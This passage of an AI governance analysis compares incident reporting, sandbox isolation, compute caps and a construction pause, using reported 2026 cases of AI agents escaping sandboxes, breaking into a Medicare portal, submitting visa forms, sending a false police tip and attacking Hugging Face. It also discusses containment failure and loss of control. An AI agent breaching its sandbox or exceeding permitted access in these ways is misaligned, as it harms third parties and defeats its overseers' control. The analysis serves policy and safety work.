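|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Might have prevented it, if someone had acted on a report of the warning signs | Probably shortened it, possibly prevented it | Unknown | No change |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Notice to the victim 26 days sooner | Prevented it | Unknown | No change |
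| Anthropic, three organisations | Little or no change | Prevented it | Unknown | No change |
| Anthropic, visa forms | Notice a few days sooner | Prevented it | Unknown | No change |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | Notice six days sooner | Prevented it | Probably no change | No change |

Isolation rules would prevent by far the most harm. A gateway that let agents read web pages but not send forms or commands would have stopped the Medicare break-in, the visa applications and the police tip. An empty allowlist would have kept Anthropic's models away from the three organisations. It is less certain that isolation would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the agents got out through a software flaw that nobody knew about. Without a shared message board, and with an automatic stop, they would probably have done much less damage.

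This test makes isolation look more effective than it is. People who already knew about the incidents came up with the duties, and a rule written in 2025 might well not have covered the message board. Anthropic also believed that its sandbox had no internet connection, so a legal duty to close the connection would have helped only if it had led someone to check whether there was one. Nearly all the disclosed cases come from training and testing, where isolation applies. None of them involves stolen weights or a biological weapon, so isolation's good score applies to only one of the four kinds of harm.

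Reporting would mostly have given victims earlier warning. With a deadline of 15 August, Services Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach 26 days sooner, but still 57 days after it happened. In July, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to find its own break-ins within three days, which suggests a larger benefit. If OpenAI had had to report its warning signs in May, Anthropic might have looked two months earlier. That would have been too late for the April break-in, but perhaps not for any later ones.

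OpenAI hasn't published the size of the model behind the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders can't tell whether a cap of 10^26 would have blocked it. A cap of 10^24, as in the MIRI draft treaty, would very probably have ruled out most of the models involved, along with their benefits. A model under that cap might still have sent the police tip, because sending a made-up message through a web form takes very little capability.

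The construction pause would have come too late to make a difference. If a data center takes two years to build, a pause would have had to begin by mid-2024 to reduce the compute available in the summer of 2026.

### Reach, speed, cost and reversal

| | Incident reporting | Isolation rules | Compute cap | Construction pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms it reaches | All four, but only after a first failure | Agents breaching limits, theft of weights | Capability growth; the others indirectly | Capability growth, weakly |
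| When it acts | Days after someone notices an incident | From the next run | From the next large training run | Often two years or more later |
| How sure the effect is | Low without other powers | High against known flaws, uncertain against stronger models | High for the size of runs, lower for capability | High for buildings, low for AI risk |
| Main cost | Staff time and legal exposure | Extra computing, less realistic tests | Lost research and services | Less capacity and dearer computing |
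| Main evasion | Not looking, or calling an incident minor | Exceptions and outside contractors | Foreign or scattered chips, better algorithms | Building elsewhere, moving chips from customers to research |
| Reversal | Easy | Easy | Easy in law, but unused compute allows a sudden jump | Easy in law, but capacity takes years to return |

Future incidents may not resemble those of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in May and June 2026, just before the Hugging Face attack. The median expert estimated a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happened, the forecast chance that it would come by 2031 was one in four. Together, these figures imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

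The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Isolation could prevent some of the cyberattacks, but it wouldn't stop a released model from making a mistake at a power company. Of the three instruments, only a compute cap strict enough to keep that model from being built would prevent the mistake. Reporting could help other power companies avoid repeating it.

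Compute rules are especially easy to evade across borders. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI can analyse governance policies, gives the example of a law that makes domestic cloud providers report large training runs, which a developer can avoid by renting chips from a provider abroad. Developers can also evade a cap by spreading a run over many small sites, and the extra cost may not deter a determined developer. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that a run of 10^25 operations costs about three times as much over connections of 100 megabits per second as it would at a single site. Further training of an existing model is even harder to detect, since it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

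An isolation rule or reporting duty also has limited reach if other countries lack one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do, and the same was true of arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Few comparable cost figures exist. The most useful one for isolation is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates what customers would lose from slower development in a hypothetical period when AI is automating AI research. The scenario begins with a 75% chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed, a figure based on one forecasting group's judgment rather than measurement.

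In Gan's most cautious policy, a developer puts all its computing into safety research for a year and serves no customers until it has finished its most capable model. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. Under a less cautious policy, they lose 4.1% over five years and about half over the first two. Each policy cuts the risk to about 8%, but the less cautious one does so only if safety research is more productive. How large the losses look therefore depends on whether a government counts two years or five.

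Some of the cost of a construction pause would fall on the places that would have hosted the data centers. *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), an opinion article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes a Cato Institute scholar who says that data center taxes helped Loudoun County, Virginia, lower its car tax. A national pause would stop construction in counties that want this revenue as well as in those that would rather keep quiet farmland.

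Whether a rule can be reversed depends partly on politics. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that governments that move to control AI often reverse about half of what they did, but usually keep some of the control. This worry applies most to a low compute cap, which needs a chip register, inspectors and perhaps limits on research, and much less to a rule about which websites a test agent can reach.

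Fist and colleagues offer a useful way to weigh these costs when nobody knows how large the danger is. They look for policies that people would not much regret if the danger turned out to be small. Such a policy should:

- target only work that could lead to serious, irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks never appear;
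- avoid putting cautious developers and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

Incident reporting and isolation during training and testing do fairly well on all five criteria. A construction pause fails at least the first three, since it also stops ordinary data centers from being built. A compute cap is better targeted, but it would probably fail the fourth if only one country adopted it.

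### An invented example with ten escapes a month

Putting numbers on the comparison requires assumptions that nobody can yet check, and every number in this example is invented. Suppose that agents across the industry escape from their sandboxes ten times a month, that every run is equally likely to produce an escape, and that every escape does the same amount of harm.

- Isolation rules cover 80% of runs and stop 90% of the escapes in them. They prevent 10 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 7.2 escapes and leave 2.8.
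- A cap on total compute halves the number of runs and leaves 5 escapes.
- Half of all escapes repeat an earlier failure, and reporting halves the repeats. It prevents 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 escapes and leaves 7.5.
- A construction pause leaves all 10 for the first two years. After that it may act like a weak cap.

Isolation beats the cap only if it prevents more than five escapes. If it covers 80% of runs, it must be more than 62.5% effective (0.5 ÷ 0.8). At 60% coverage, it must be more than 83% effective, and at 50% even a perfect sandbox can only equal the cap.

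Exceptions can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the 20% of runs outside the rules are the ones with open web access, and they cause half of all escapes. Isolation then applies to only five of the ten escapes a month. If it prevents 90% of those, 5.5 escapes remain, slightly more than under the cap. Drafters should therefore ask what share of the danger a rule covers, which may be very different from the share of runs. The cap has a similar weakness, because developers choose which runs to give up. A developer that halved its runs by cutting routine ones and keeping all its hacking tests would prevent fewer than half of its escapes.

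### If more capable models do more harm

So far the example treats a false police tip and an attack on a hospital as equally harmful. Suppose instead that harm rises with capability, and that the cap limits both the number of runs and how capable models become. If an escape causes harm of 1 for a model built under the cap and r for a model built without it, isolation leaves harm of 2.8 × r and the cap leaves 5. The cap therefore leaves less harm than isolation when r is more than about 1.8.

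Whether r is that large may depend on the kind of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to compare a future with slow AI progress until 2030 to one with rapid progress. For 2031, the median expert predicted reported American cybercrime losses of $46 billion in the slow future and $70 billion in the rapid one, a ratio of about 1.5. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% in the slow future and 5% in the rapid one, a ratio of 5. If these ratios were a fair guide to r, isolation would protect people better from cybercrime and a cap would protect them better from catastrophe.

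These forecasts are only a loose guide, because the experts were forecasting whole futures that differ in many ways besides the harm from a single escape. The two futures are also very far apart. In the slow one, AI is still a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. A cap would have to be very strict to keep the world in the slow future.

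The ranking can also change over time. If harm per escape starts out the same with or without a compute cap, then doubles every year without the cap and stays constant with it, isolation prevents more harm than the cap for only about ten months. But better algorithms make models more capable even under a fixed cap. If harm per escape grows by 50% a year under the cap, isolation prevents more harm for about two years, provided it remains 90% effective.

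The result also depends on the type of cap. A cap on the total compute a developer uses can halve the number of runs but leave each model as capable as before, so r stays at 1 and isolation prevents more harm. A cap on the size of training runs limits capability but may leave the number of runs unchanged. In that case, all ten escapes still occur, and r has to exceed about 3.6 for the cap to prevent more harm than isolation.

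### The case for isolation

People who favour isolation can point to the incidents of 2026, in which agents repeatedly had a connection or permission that their task did not need, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop them. One of Anthropic's smaller models sent the police tip, so this didn't take an especially large model. A developer can close a connection within days and then test the fix by trying to get out of the sandbox. A compute cap would leave the connection open, and an agent in one of the remaining runs could still find it.

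Isolation also seems to be less of a burden for each escape it prevents. OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% to computing. If isolation adds the same to the 80% of runs it covers, total computing rises by 16%. In the invented example, that is about 2.2 percentage points for each of the 7.2 escapes prevented. The cap eliminates half of all runs to prevent five escapes, or 10 points for each one. These figures leave out the staff time needed to isolate systems, but it would have to be very large to make the two burdens equal.

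Slower development may not make people safer. Gan separates the danger of operating a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each advance. A slowdown spreads the same advances over more months, so it increases the danger from operation and leaves the danger from training unchanged, unless researchers use the extra time to learn how to make models safer.

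One rule in Gan's scenario reserves minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, which stretches development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. If the research produces protection, similar rules lower the chance by 15 to 71 points, depending on how the research works. The case for slowing down therefore depends heavily on how developers use the extra time. A regulator could require them to spend it on safety, but would often struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable.

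### The case for limits on scale

Supporters of a cap reply that the failures recorded so far poorly predict the worst ones. A sandbox works only while its builders are better at closing holes than the agents inside are at finding them. Fist and colleagues report that AI's cybersecurity capabilities double every five months, which is more than fivefold growth a year. Defenders can use the same models to look for holes first, as OpenAI has done, but an agent can escape through any important hole they miss.

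*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), warns that firewalls and other traditional security tools may be insufficient, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

The risk of a catastrophe depends less on the average number of escapes than on the chance that any one of them is disastrous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one escape in 10,000 causes a catastrophe. Ten escapes a month carry a risk of about 1.2% a year, and isolation reduces it to about 0.3%. If stronger models raise the chance to one in 100, the same isolation leaves a risk of about 29% a year. Without isolation, a compute cap that halved the number of runs and kept the chance at one in 10,000 would leave a risk of about 0.6% a year.

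Isolation also has to end eventually, because developers build models to sell them. After release, an agent works on customers' real systems, and some customers may want it to do harm. Of the four instruments, only limits on compute can still reduce the danger at that stage by making the model less capable, and they don't require anyone to predict how the harm will happen. Supporters add that setting a cap too strictly is the safer mistake, because a government can lift the cap later but can't undo human extinction.

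These are good reasons to doubt that isolation will be enough, but they don't show that a cap would work. Existing models can already break into government portals, and a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. A cap in one country could also increase global risk. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country with a rival six months behind. If the leader halts completely, the rival catches up in 12 months. Some domestic rules, including a monthly ceiling on risk, make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the global risk. They slow the leader when models are most capable, which lets the rival catch up. The numbers are illustrative, but they support a joint cap much better than a unilateral one.

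The disagreement depends largely on how quickly isolation becomes less effective as models improve, and on how steeply harm rises with capability. Developers could start to measure the decline in isolation by having each new model attack the same sandboxes. The relationship between capability and harm is much harder to measure safely, and for the worst outcomes people will have to keep relying on judgment.

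### What surveys of experts add

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of AI policies by experts. In it, 24 American experts assessed 11 kinds of measure over three rounds. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks highest, together with voluntary safety standards, and rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. They weren't very optimistic about any of the measures, and they became more sceptical about feasibility as the survey went on.

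Mapped roughly onto the three instruments, the experts' answers put reporting with a safe harbour ahead of compulsory isolation, and probably ahead of a cap too. But the experts were judging desirability and feasibility, and a measure can be easy to adopt and still prevent little harm. They also answered in January and February 2025, well over a year before the break-ins at Medicare and Hugging Face. Voluntary standards look less promising now, after a year in which developers with their own published safety frameworks lost track of their agents.

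The experts' political forecasts are also dated. They thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, but the November 2026 elections make that less certain. Wiblin sees ambiguous signs that mandatory incident reporting and kill switches might each attract a supermajority in Congress. He doesn't include a compute cap or a construction pause among the measures with that much support. Reporting may therefore become law first, even if isolation would prevent more harm.

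### How the instruments combine

If each instrument removes the same share of escapes whether or not the others are in force, the share that remains under all of them is the product of the shares that would remain under each alone. The figures again come from the invented example.

| Combination | Escapes left each month |
|---|---|
| Isolation and reporting | 2.8 × 0.75 = 2.1 |
| Isolation and cap | 2.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 |
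| Cap and reporting | 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 |
| All three | 2.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.05 |

This assumes that the instruments are independent, meaning that whether one would stop a particular escape has nothing to do with whether another would. They probably overlap. Isolation is best at closing known holes, so it may already prevent most of the repeats that reporting would have prevented. Reporting would prevent none of the 2.8 remaining escapes if all were new and half of them if all were repeats, so isolation and reporting together could leave anywhere from 1.4 to 2.8 escapes.

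Multiplying also leaves out the ways one instrument can improve another. If regulators learned from reports which kinds of run the isolation rules had missed, and coverage rose from 80% to 90%, isolation would leave 1.9 escapes instead of 2.8. That reduction of 0.9 is larger than the 0.7 that reporting adds if the instruments work independently.

Reports bring this benefit only if someone can act on them. *GPS-Bench* points out that a developer could report a serious incident and keep the harmful system running. It recommends backing reporting with a power to pause the system, revoke its approval or deny it compute, and treats extra report templates and lower reporting thresholds as weak remedies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that existing regulators could already deal with some of the risks that reports uncover, and that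 a review of their powers would show where they need new ones.

Reports could also provide evidence for or against a cap, especially if they cover more than incidents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends confidential reporting to governments, and lists AI subversion incidents and developers' compute allocation among the most promising subjects to report. A regulator with both kinds of data could check whether agents undermine their developers' controls more often as more compute goes into automated research. If they did, the case for limiting that research would rest on observed behaviour as well as forecasts.

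The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, proposes a conditional form of pacing that could use such evidence. The government would first set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. Developers that crossed a threshold would then have incentives to move resources into safer research or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would avoid most of the drawbacks of a cap while the danger remained low, but the government would have to agree on the thresholds before it needed them.

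One of those thresholds could be for the effectiveness of isolation. In the invented example, a cap becomes the better choice when isolation is less than 62.5% effective. Suppose an outside evaluator stages 200 escape attempts with a new model and the barriers stop 120, or 60%. With so few attempts, the true figure could plausibly be from 53% to 67%. A regulator that waited for certainty might act too late, so tightening the rules when the measured figure dropped below about 75% would be safer.

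The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes regulating risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) from each company, and the government could require it to stay below, for example, 1% a month. Each company could then choose its own mix of isolation, slower training and safety research. The group considers this the best system in principle but expects it to need more preparation and to be difficult to run competently. A limit of 1% a month would also still allow a risk of about 11% a year from each company.

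A cap and a construction pause also affect each other. If developers keep adding chips while a cap holds back training, they will have a lot of spare compute when the cap ends and could advance very quickly. The same growth makes an international cap harder to maintain. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner as its compute grows, so deterring it takes increasing monitoring. With the paper's illustrative numbers, an agreement can last 18.9 months before monitoring costs more than one of the countries gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

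A construction pause would slow the growth of compute, which would presumably help such an agreement last longer, a benefit separate from any effect on electricity bills. However, both countries would need to pause. If only the leader stopped building, its rival's compute could catch up, and in Gan's calculations a rival with equal compute needs 4.4 months rather than 12 to close a six-month gap.
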